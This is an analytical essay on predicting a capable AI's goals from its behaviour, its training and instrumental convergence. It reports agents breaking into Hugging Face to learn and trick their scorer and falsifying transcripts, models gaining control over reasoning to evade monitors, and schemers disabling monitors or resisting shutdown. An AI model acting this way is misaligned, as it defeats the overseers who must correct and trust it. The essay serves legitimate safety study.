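Yet people routinely guess each other's goals, and often agree. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier walks on which she had gone straight to the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the later walks there. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can do this only because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way of getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have learned them from observed behaviour alone. They hope that a few weak assumptions of this kind, with enough data, would still make it possible to discover goals.

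### When the agent is stronger than the observer

The assumptions people share are about other people. They also work best when the observer can see what the agent should have done. The people who judged the walker knew that something had gone wrong because they had a map and could find a better route to either place.

An observer can't reliably read a much stronger agent's goals off its behaviour. When Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad to a weaker player, it may have made a mistake, be following a plan too deep for the player to see, or be pursuing a goal other than winning. If the player looked for a deep plan and found none, she could dismiss that explanation for an agent weaker than herself, but her failure to find one proves little about a stronger agent.

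The calculation also fails when the agent is far more capable than the observer. Inverse reinforcement learning compares what the agent did with what it would do if it had each candidate goal. A passenger can work out the best route to the airport, but by Vinge's Principle, an observer would have to play as well as Deep Blue to work out the best move for a player who wants to win. If she uses her own idea of good play instead, the hypothesis that Deep Blue wants to win will fit worst on the moves where Deep Blue sees further than she does. A false hypothesis, such as that Deep Blue likes moving bishops, might fit her calculations better.

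She can get round this by looking at results, which under Vingean uncertainty are easier to predict than moves. After ten straight victories over good opponents, she can infer that the player is trying to win without understanding its bishop moves. This method only works if the results arrive soon and she can see them. If an agent is working towards something twenty years away, she has only its intermediate moves to go on, which she can't interpret.

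An agent that knows it is being watched can also choose what to show. A chess hustler deliberately loses a few low-stakes games, and his victim sees a poor player who is trying to win. As long as a hustler and a poor player would behave the same way at low stakes, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a victim who reasons faultlessly can't learn from these games which one he is facing. He can find out only when it would cost the hustler money to keep pretending, and by then the victim may have a lot of money at stake.

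Weaker agents deceive too, of course. A stronger one is more likely to know which situations are tests.

### What competence buys back

If the observer may assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, they can rule out much of the table, including the planner that always picks the worst move and the one that ignores its reward. They can't rule out the reward for playing exactly Deep Blue's moves, since Deep Blue's play is perfect by that standard. But once the planner is fixed, a preference for simple goals begins to help the observer choose between rewards, because "win the game" is a much shorter goal than a list of the right move in every position.

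The assumption that an agent picks the best move is more reasonable for a very capable agent than for a human, so in this respect the capable agent's goals are easier to infer from its behaviour. But the assumption is little help to an observer who can't tell which move is best.

Competence also leaves goals and beliefs entangled, since an agent does what is best according to its own picture of the world. Here is a version of an example from Levine. A patient has one of two diseases. Treatment A can cure only the first and treatment B only the second. An experimenter varies the probability of the first disease, tells the agent what it is each time, and finds that the agent switches from B to A when it reaches 25 per cent. At that point the two treatments must be equally attractive:

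0.25 × (chance that A works) × (value of curing disease 1) = 0.75 × (chance that B works) × (value of curing disease 2)

If the experimenter knows that the agent values both cures equally, she can conclude that it believes A to be three times as effective as B. If she knows that it believes them equally effective, she can conclude that it cares three times as much about curing the first disease. If she knows neither, she can infer from the switch only the product of the two ratios, how much more the agent values the first cure and how much more effective it believes A to be.

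Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this trick into a theorem, which Levine explains. Suppose we know the agent's utility function, and the agent acts optimally under each of a large family of changes to its surroundings. For nearly all problems of the kind they study, its choices then determine the part of its causal model that matters to its utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its choices determine an approximate version of that part. A later result with David Abel covers agents that can pursue many goals on request. The longer the chains of tasks such an agent can handle, the more accurate the recovered model. In both cases the experimenter already knows the goal. Levine writes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover the goal and the model together from behaviour, even in principle.

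### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out exactly how much an observer can infer about what an agent will do in an environment where she has never watched it. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its world and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume grounding, which means that the model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where she has observed the agent. She can see how much utility the agent gets, on a scale from 0 to 1, and she needs data on every decision, so the agent must have tried each one at least sometimes.

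In a one-page summary, Bellot and colleagues describe this as assuming only that the agent is competent. That understates the assumption about utility, under which the observer already knows most of what the agent wants.

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions as the difference in their expected utility in the new environment, according to the agent's own model. The observer doesn't know that model, but she can find the smallest gap across all models consistent with her data. If that gap is above zero, the agent will not take the worse decision, and the agent is called weakly predictable. The agent is strongly predictable if she can exclude every decision but one.

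Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, Old and New. The patients' blood pressure takes one of two values, and 40 per cent of them have the value 1. New cures all of these patients, while Old cures half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1, and the problem is to predict which treatment the AI will prefer.

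The data don't determine the choice between New and Old. The observer knows what happens to the 40 per cent whose blood pressure was already 1, but not what the treatments would do for the other 60 per cent once the drug had changed theirs. If New would make all of that 60 per cent well and Old none, New succeeds in 100 per cent of cases and Old in 20. If the reverse is true, New succeeds in 40 per cent and Old in 80. The preference gap in favour of New therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues write out two complete causal models that agree on everything the observer has seen but under which opposite treatments are better.

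In this simple case, where blood pressure doesn't depend on the treatment, she can rule out Old only if

P(well and pressure 1, with New) − P(well and pressure 1, with Old) > P(pressure not 1)

She can be certain that the AI will not choose Old only if the known advantage is larger than the unknown part of the population. Here the advantage is 0.2 and the unknown part is 0.6. If 80 per cent of the patients had started with a blood pressure of 1, and the treatments had worked just as well on them, the advantage would have been 0.4 and the unknown part 0.2, and she could have been certain. Bellot and colleagues prove that their general version of this condition is exact, so whenever it fails, there is some model on which the AI would choose the treatment she hoped to exclude.

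Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range, while vagueness about the new environment widens it. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the data exclude nothing. In a less vague case, the AI moves to a hospital for older patients, and both sides know that 90 per cent of them have a blood pressure of 1 but not why. The guaranteed minimum for New over Old is then −0.55, which is worse than −0.4, and for Old over New it is −1, which is no guarantee.

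The observer might also want to know whether the AI believes that it treats people fairly. On one common definition, a decision is fair to a patient if its expected utility would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can never determine this from behaviour. The possible values of the difference in expected utility always cover a range of width 1 and include zero, so the observer cannot conclude either that the AI believes its decisions are unfair or that it believes they are close to fair. The observer can learn a little more about harm. If harm means the benefit a patient loses because the AI chose New over Old, the figures in the example imply that the AI's own estimate of the average harm is between 0 and 0.4.

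All this assumes that the AI wants what the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues relax the assumption by supposing that the AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the hospital's at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is well by the hospital's test. The guaranteed minimum for New over Old then drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, it drops to −1 and the bounds are uninformative. The 90 per cent figure is a claim about the agent's goal, and the observer has to get it from somewhere other than these data.

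### Reading the agent's reasoning

Besides watching what an agent does, an observer may be able to see how it reached its decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Calling makes sense if she wants to win and has judged from the cards that she probably will, but also if she wants to lose and has judged from Bob's confident manner that she probably will. If she were a program, somebody could read the code and see whether it based its decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. This only works if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest.

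Investigators used evidence of this kind in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the break-in for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the exercises. OpenAI's early account, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, had given the more obvious motive, that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

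The break-in fits either aim. The evidence that distinguished the two was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Many of the agents were already confident that their exercise had no solution, so a stolen answer would have been of little use. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This describes what most of the roughly 700 participating agents wanted. Others were looking for solutions to particular exercises, or for credentials and infrastructure that the group could share.

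The evidence is imperfect. Three people couldn't read all the material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small share of the activity was missing from their data, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small tests. But the agents under study showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it, and this makes the reasoning more believable. It reveals an instrumental goal, understanding the scorer, and the goal behind it, getting a passing mark. It doesn't establish whether the agents wanted the mark for its own sake, and the investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

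Later models may not be so easy to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, but the trend led it to call for ways of auditing a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That is encouraging, but this behavioural evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

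## Can its goals be predicted from the way it was made?

An observer who can't trust an agent's behaviour may still know how it was made. Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will want. The first is its design. If programmers can give it a goal that it will pursue stably, anyone who knows which goal they intend can predict what it will want before they build it. The second is inheritance, because a machine that copies a human brain in fine detail might keep that person's motives after becoming far more intelligent. The third is that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so an observer can expect them without knowing the final goal.

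Bostrom himself urges caution about inheritance, since copying the brain or improving the copy later could corrupt the person's values. Nobody has yet copied a human brain, but today's language models also derive from people, though more loosely. They first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it written by people (pre-training), and developers then train them further to act as helpful assistants (post-training). *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, it makes sense to reason about an AI's psychology much as one would about a person's. The paper also recommends adding admirable AI characters to the training text.

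That text already contains many bad characters, including the murderous computers of science fiction. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) cites a preliminary experiment in which a model's tendency to pursue reward, even against instructions, seemed to depend partly on whether it had read documents claiming that AI models do this. The paper leaves open whether later training would remove such effects. Inheritance is therefore a better guide to the goals of an assistant that has had little further training than to those of a system that became far more capable through a great deal of it.

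### Why training leaves the goal open

A machine's goals can be predicted from its design only if its designers can put a goal into it, and the developers of a neural network don't write one in. They reward some of its outputs, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes many small changes to the network's internal numbers so that it produces more outputs of that kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, what the developers ask for doesn't capture what they want, as when a law has a loophole. In goal misgeneralisation, the AI learns a goal that makes it behave as intended throughout training and testing, but differently once it is in use. This can happen even if the developers specified their goal perfectly.

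Kokotajlo's example is a tiny network that learned to find a piece of cheese in small virtual mazes. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the network walked straight past it and headed for the top-right corner. At least three goals fit the training equally well:

| Goal | Cheese in the top right, as in training | Cheese elsewhere |
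|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | Gets the cheese | Gets the cheese |
| Go to the top-right corner, then get any cheese there | Gets the cheese | Goes to the corner |
| Get the cheese if it is in the top right, otherwise avoid it | Gets the cheese | Keeps away from the cheese |

A network with any of these goals would have earned full reward, so its training record doesn't change their relative odds. Moving the cheese shows which goal the network has, but predicting the goal before that test requires a prior, and most of the dispute about predicting AI goals is over where to get one.

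### Counting the goals that fit

The simplest method is to count the goals that fit the training and give each the same probability. In a maze with nine rooms, for example, a goal could be a rule that assigns a room to head for to each possible position of the cheese. In training the cheese is always in the top-right room, so a rule earns full reward if it assigns the top-right room to that position, whatever it assigns to the other eight. That leaves 9⁸ rules, or about 43 million, and only one of them always leads to the cheese. If all the rules were equally probable, a network trained this way would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the cheese in at least half of the eight new positions.

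Joe Carlsmith used an argument of this type in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can later gain power to pursue some other goal. Carlsmith reasons that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to earn it. More possible schemers than possible non-schemers would therefore do well in training, so he argues that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

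Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody in which the same reasoning implies that neural networks should never learn anything except the examples in their training data. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer them all has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answer to the 992 samples shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits. Nearly all the remaining ways get nearly all the other problems wrong, yet real networks learn to add.

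Training finds good solutions even though the network could also reach bad ones. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but did little better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training started among many such solutions and still produced a network that got 98.5 per cent of the new examples right.

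The nine-room maze shows the same problem. If the developers sometimes put the cheese in one other room, the number of rules that fit falls to 9⁷, and a uniform prior still gives the intended goal a probability of only one in 4.8 million. But one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a very similar experiment with a video game. A network had learned to run to the right rather than to collect a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this, whereas anyone relying on counting would have expected almost no difference.

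Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They argue that it works for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect to see dice balanced on their corners. The blog post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. The question has no answer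 unless we specify how the line is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

A commenter on the post objected that goals friendly to humans make up a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any way of dividing them, unless one builds in a lot of specific information to favour them. The author replied with an example from biology. Presumably very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs readily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours harmless goals the way evolution favours legs. The author grants that counting possibilities provides some evidence, but says this evidence gets weaker the less those possibilities have to do with how developers train AI.

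Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a looser version of his argument more compelling. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids them. They reply that people used to make the same argument about overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but fails on others.

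But overfitting and scheming differ in an important way. An overfitted network gives wrong answers to new questions, and its developers notice. A schemer that understands its situation gives the right answers to new questions too, for as long as it thinks that it is in training or under test. The mountain of evidence that networks generalise therefore counts heavily against overfitting but not against scheming, because both a schemer and an honest model would have produced it. Another commenter on the essay puts this in terms of goals, and says that every goal is compatible with the training problems once an agent is clever enough to play along. (The same commenter agrees that the point doesn't apply to the networks that collect coins, and isn't sure that it applies to the best current language models.)

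Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their parody doesn't justify a figure that low, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They also offer some direct evidence against it. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. This is a reason for a lower prior, but it doesn't seem enough by itself to justify one in a thousand.

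### Does an AI have a goal to predict?

Belrose and Pope's more radical objection is that the counting argument treats an AI as if it had a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves goals. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, the AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and its goal is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They think training would rarely produce a separate goal slot, because staying ready to pursue any goal is inefficient.

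Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal goal may not describe what the system does. In a hospital planner, for example, a language model might propose many plans for an operation, and a second program, trained on past cases, might pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect, this system would find plans that merely fool the second program, such as having the staff clean the operating room over and over without operating on anybody. They don't expect it to avoid lawsuits by ever more cunning means, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers.

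This is a good reason not to assume that a learned goal will be neat, but as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out, we still have to predict the behaviour that the goal summarises. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which of the many patterns in the training data will matter most in situations unlike those in training. For example, even if we stop talking about what the network in the maze wanted, we still need to know where it will go when somebody moves the cheese.

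### Favouring simple goals

If counting is unreliable because it gives every goal the same weight, the obvious fix is to give simpler goals more weight. Suppose that each extra bit in a goal's shortest description halves its probability. Say "go to the cheese" takes 10 bits, while an arbitrary rule for the nine-room maze takes 15 bits for the instruction "follow this table" and 25.4 bits for the table itself. Each arbitrary rule is more than a billion times less probable than "go to the cheese". But there are 43 million such rules, so together they are only 32 times less probable. If the instruction to follow a table took 5 bits, they would together be 32 times more probable than "go to the cheese".

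This is why some defenders of the counting argument say that it was always about simplicity. One points out that "pick a goal at random" is a short instruction, so a preference for short descriptions doesn't rule out a strange goal. Another commenter replied that once the possible goals are weighted, the conclusion depends on the weights rather than the count. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible value for its bias is wrong, but it doesn't follow that a guess close to 0.6 is almost certainly wrong.

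A preference for simplicity helps us predict a network's goals only if we know what is simple for the network. In English, "get the cheese" is shorter than the goal the network in the maze learned. Kokotajlo concludes that some concepts must be easier than others for a given kind of network to pick up as goals, and he calls predicting which ones "more an art than a science (if even that)". Levine, writing for mathematicians in September 2026, still lists as a research question how training selects one algorithm from the many that fit the data. The simplest goal that fits the data also may not be the one the developers wanted.

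### Asking which motives training would select

One can ask what training does to an AI that has certain goals, instead of comparing the goals themselves. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris did this in 2025 with the behavioural selection model, which one of them later restated in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. In this model, a cognitive pattern is whatever goes on inside an AI that leads it to choose certain actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions and weakens the others. The patterns most likely to control the AI after its release are therefore those that got selected because of the actions they produced during training.

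Three kinds of pattern are good at getting selected in training. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Schemers have a different long-term goal, and try to get selected because it will give them the power to achieve that goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower drives that happened to work well in training, such as an urge to flatter the user or to write code that passes the known tests without solving the problem.

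If there is one best way to behave in training, an ideal AI that wants high marks, an ideal schemer and an ideal kludge will all behave that way. But suppose a coding AI cheats on its tests, and its developers want to know what a much more capable version would do. If it cheats because it wants high marks, the more capable version may look for new ways to get them, including deceiving or manipulating the people who give them. A schemer would cheat for as long as that helped it get released, and then might try to disable the systems that monitor it. A kludge has habits that suit its training tasks, and is unlikely to carry out a competent plan unlike any it encountered in training.

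The model does exclude some motives, because a pattern that made the AI fail its training tasks would not have lasted. But it doesn't determine how probable each of the three remaining motives is, so one must again rely on a prior. The later post also acknowledges a serious omission, which is that an AI may change its motives by reflecting on them. The post says this "might be the dominant cause". Many human motives come from culture rather than natural selection, and the post predicts something similar once AI systems can remember more and communicate better with each other. The model is therefore less useful for a far more capable agent, which would presumably reflect more.

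### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress in AI that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. They had to decide what goals their imagined AI systems would have, and Kokotajlo set out the possibilities in an accompanying forecast about Agent-3, a system that can do the work of a research engineer ten times faster than a human. Agent-3 understands human ideas at least as well as people do, so if it ends up with the wrong goal, the reason won't be that it misunderstood what its developers meant.

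Agent-3's developers would probably hope that it adopts the goal in their written specification, a document that says how the AI should behave. The specification is used directly in training, but the people and AI systems that grade Agent-3's work can only reward what looks like compliance, so an AI that appears honest may score higher than one that is honest. Agent-3 might instead follow what the developers meant, even where the specification is badly worded. Kokotajlo thinks intentions influence training less than the specification does, and hundreds of employees won't all intend the same thing.

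Agent-3 might also adopt a distorted version of either. Suppose the specification tells it to act in humanity's best interests. An AI that kept stopping to ask whether its work served those interests would finish fewer tasks, so training would tend to favour the convenient belief that its work does serve them.

Agent-3 might also come to want the reward itself. This would be the surest way to score well, and training would keep correcting an AI that aimed at anything else. On the other hand, evolution and learning have produced very few people who care mainly about their brains' own reward signals. The closest cases Kokotajlo can think of are heroin addicts and people who consciously put their own happiness first. Developers could also test for this goal by offering the AI a large reward for something the specification plainly forbids.

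The AI might instead want some proxy for reward, like the corner of the maze, or want knowledge or resources for their own sake because they were so often useful in training. The last category covers everything else, from the habits of fictional robots to moral conclusions the AI reached by reasoning.

Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the probability that a given kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour:

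| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumental goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

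More than one kind can be prominent, so the figures don't have to add up to 100 per cent. The first six rows add up to 260 per cent for Kokotajlo and 250 for each of the others, so all three expect two or three of the six kinds to be prominent. They agree much less about which ones. Kokotajlo's probability that reward will be prominent is ten times Larsen's, although they are considering the same imaginary AI and know the same arguments.

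They come closest to agreeing that Agent-3 will have different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that pursues reward 95 per cent of the time but follows the specification whenever it clearly forbids something. He compares this to a company that maximises profit until a disaster happens nearby, and then sends help. The company doesn't always weigh relief against profit, or it would also give money to distant disasters. Someone who had watched it only in ordinary years would have no reason to expect it to help. Kokotajlo also thinks that in situations very unlike its training, an AI might extend its goals almost at random while remaining highly competent.

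The scenario needed a definite answer, so its authors decided that Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, would want instrumental goals for their own sake. Kokotajlo describes how that might happen. At first the AI gathers information and resources because they help it to be a good assistant. But working out the reason every time uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes that step, until the AI simply wants information and resources.

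Lifland discussed this choice in August 2026 on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He recalled that they gave that particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and said that any specific prediction of an AI's goals will be unlikely to come true. It is reasonable to treat the forecast this way, spreading probability over broad kinds of goal and taking the scenario's story as one possibility among many.

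### What trained models pursue

Kokotajlo was writing about a machine that doesn't exist, but researchers can test the models that do. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and made them choose one, repeating the question with the order reversed. They then looked for a utility function that would account for each model's choices. Because the choices were not perfectly consistent, they gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

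P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model should choose either outcome half the time. The wider the gap, the more consistently it should choose the better one.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable a model was, the better a utility function fitted its choices. In one test, they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, but for the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

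Some of the measured preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves on which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life had the same fitted utility as about ten American ones. GPT-4o also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These results don't mean that the model has ever traded lives at that rate, or would if it had the chance, and the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. More reassuringly, the larger models generally disliked outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

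More capable models also had more similar preferences, even when they came from different developers. If that continued, one could predict a good deal about a future model's preferences from those of today's models. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping pre-training text. If they are right, today's models would be a poor guide to an agent that had learned most of what it knows by trial and error. Preferring one sentence to another is also different from having a goal, since the models gave up nothing when they chose and their choices had no consequences.

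Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. If an AI is pursuing the wrong goal, its errors should be consistent, whereas an AI with no stable goal will fail in a different way each time. They separated the two by giving models the same task over and over, usually at least 30 times, and splitting the errors into

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same between attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means the share of the total error that comes from variance. At 0 the model always makes the same mistake, and at 1 its mistakes have no pattern.

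Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors were. This was partly because models reason for longer about hard questions, but the pattern also held between shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers predict that as AI systems take on harder tasks, their failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

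This seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who found that preferences became more coherent as models improved. But they had models choose between two sentences by answering with one letter. That is an easy task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent on easy tasks. Neither study shows how consistent a model's goals would be over weeks of independent work.

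Incoherence is also only the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.50, with 0.30 from bias and 0.20 from variance, and a larger one has a total of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 40 to 60 per cent, but the larger model has less bias and less variance. If a far more capable agent made very few errors, knowing that most of them were random would tell us little about what it was doing the rest of the time. For some of the safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the wording of the answers varied, which is even weaker evidence about goals, since an agent can reach the same outcome in many ways.

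Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and extending their trends to a superintelligence requires assuming that nothing important changes along the way. But a superintelligence could get away with more. None of these models had a real opportunity to take power from the people testing it, and no one could safely give a far more capable agent that opportunity as a test. If such an agent wanted power and hid this by answering every question correctly, Hägele and colleagues' method would record no error.

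## Do very capable agents have goals in common?

An observer may be able to predict a more capable agent's instrumental goals even if neither its behaviour nor its origin reveals its final goals. Similarly, you can be fairly sure that everyone in the queue at a cash machine wants money, even if you can't guess what they want it for. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He claimed that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations.

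Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. It can't count anything once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running. If somebody changed its goal to counting seashells, it would count less sand, so it has a reason to protect its goal. More cameras and computers would speed up the count, and better knowledge of tides would make it more accurate. An AI that wanted to calculate the digits of π would also have reasons to stay on, keep its goal and get more computers, although neither AI values survival or resources for their own sake.

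These reasons matter only to an agent that can recognise them. Deep Blue couldn't win a game after somebody unplugged it, but it would never have resisted, because it considered only chess moves. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI would resist being switched off only if it chose actions by their consequences across many subjects and knew some facts about its own situation, such as that it runs on hardware with an off switch.

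I. J. Good, the statistician who described the ultraintelligent machine, proved in the 1960s that an agent that maximises expected utility never lowers it by acquiring free information. The philosopher Christian Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the agent can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway. A driver who hears a traffic report, for example, can still take his usual road. Tarsney assumes that learning something doesn't change what the agent wants.

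### One outcome or several

A toy case shows how an observer could predict a choice without knowing the agent's goal. An agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, while the right door leads to a room where it can choose any one of k outcomes. To represent her ignorance of the agent's goal, the observer draws the value of every outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the k + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the most valuable, and only one of them is on the left, so

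P(the right door is best) = k / (k + 1)

The probability that the agent chooses the right-hand door is 50 per cent if there is one outcome behind it, 67 per cent if there are two, and 99 per cent if there are 99. The shape of the distribution of values makes no difference. Suppose the left-hand door means being switched off and the right-hand door means staying on, with 99 outcomes to choose from afterwards. The observer should expect the agent to stay on, even though she has assumed nothing about whether it values its own survival.

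The right door has this advantage only because the agent can choose among the k outcomes behind it. If a lottery picked one of them instead, the value of the right door would be their average. For any distribution symmetric about its mean, the single outcome on the left is as likely to be above that average as below it, so the probability that the right door is better would be 50 per cent however large k is.

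The result also depends on drawing the values independently. Suppose the 99 outcomes are of three kinds, and the agent doesn't care about differences within a kind. The 99 outcomes then have only three separate values, so the probability is 75 per cent rather than 99. An observer who doesn't know what the agent cares about doesn't know how many outcomes to count. The two watchers who divided the airport traffic differently had the same problem.

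Finally, the values must come from the same distribution. Suppose the agent's developers tried to make it prefer being switched off when asked, with a 60 per cent chance of success. If they failed, its values are random, as before. The overall probability that it will want to stay on is then 0.4 × 0.99, or about 40 per cent.

### Reassigning the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, look for a similar result that doesn't start from a particular distribution. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They take a reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. In the toy case with one outcome on the left and two on the right, suppose the rewards are 5, 3 and 1. There are six ways to assign them. The 5 is on the right in four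 of these, so the right door is best in two thirds of them, as the formula predicts.

Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour one action over another if the first gives the agent a copy of the second's options, and possibly more. "Most" here means that, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of reassigning them among situations favour the first action as favour the second. In their example, from the video game *Pac-Man*, going left would run the player into a ghost and end the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of situations in which he could remain. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

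The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If an agent cares only about its next reward, it compares the states immediately to the left and right, and the options beyond them make no difference.

Turner and colleagues also define power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the "off" state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose to stay in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such rewards. But if the observer is certain that the agent is rewarded only for being off, the "off" state gives it the most power.

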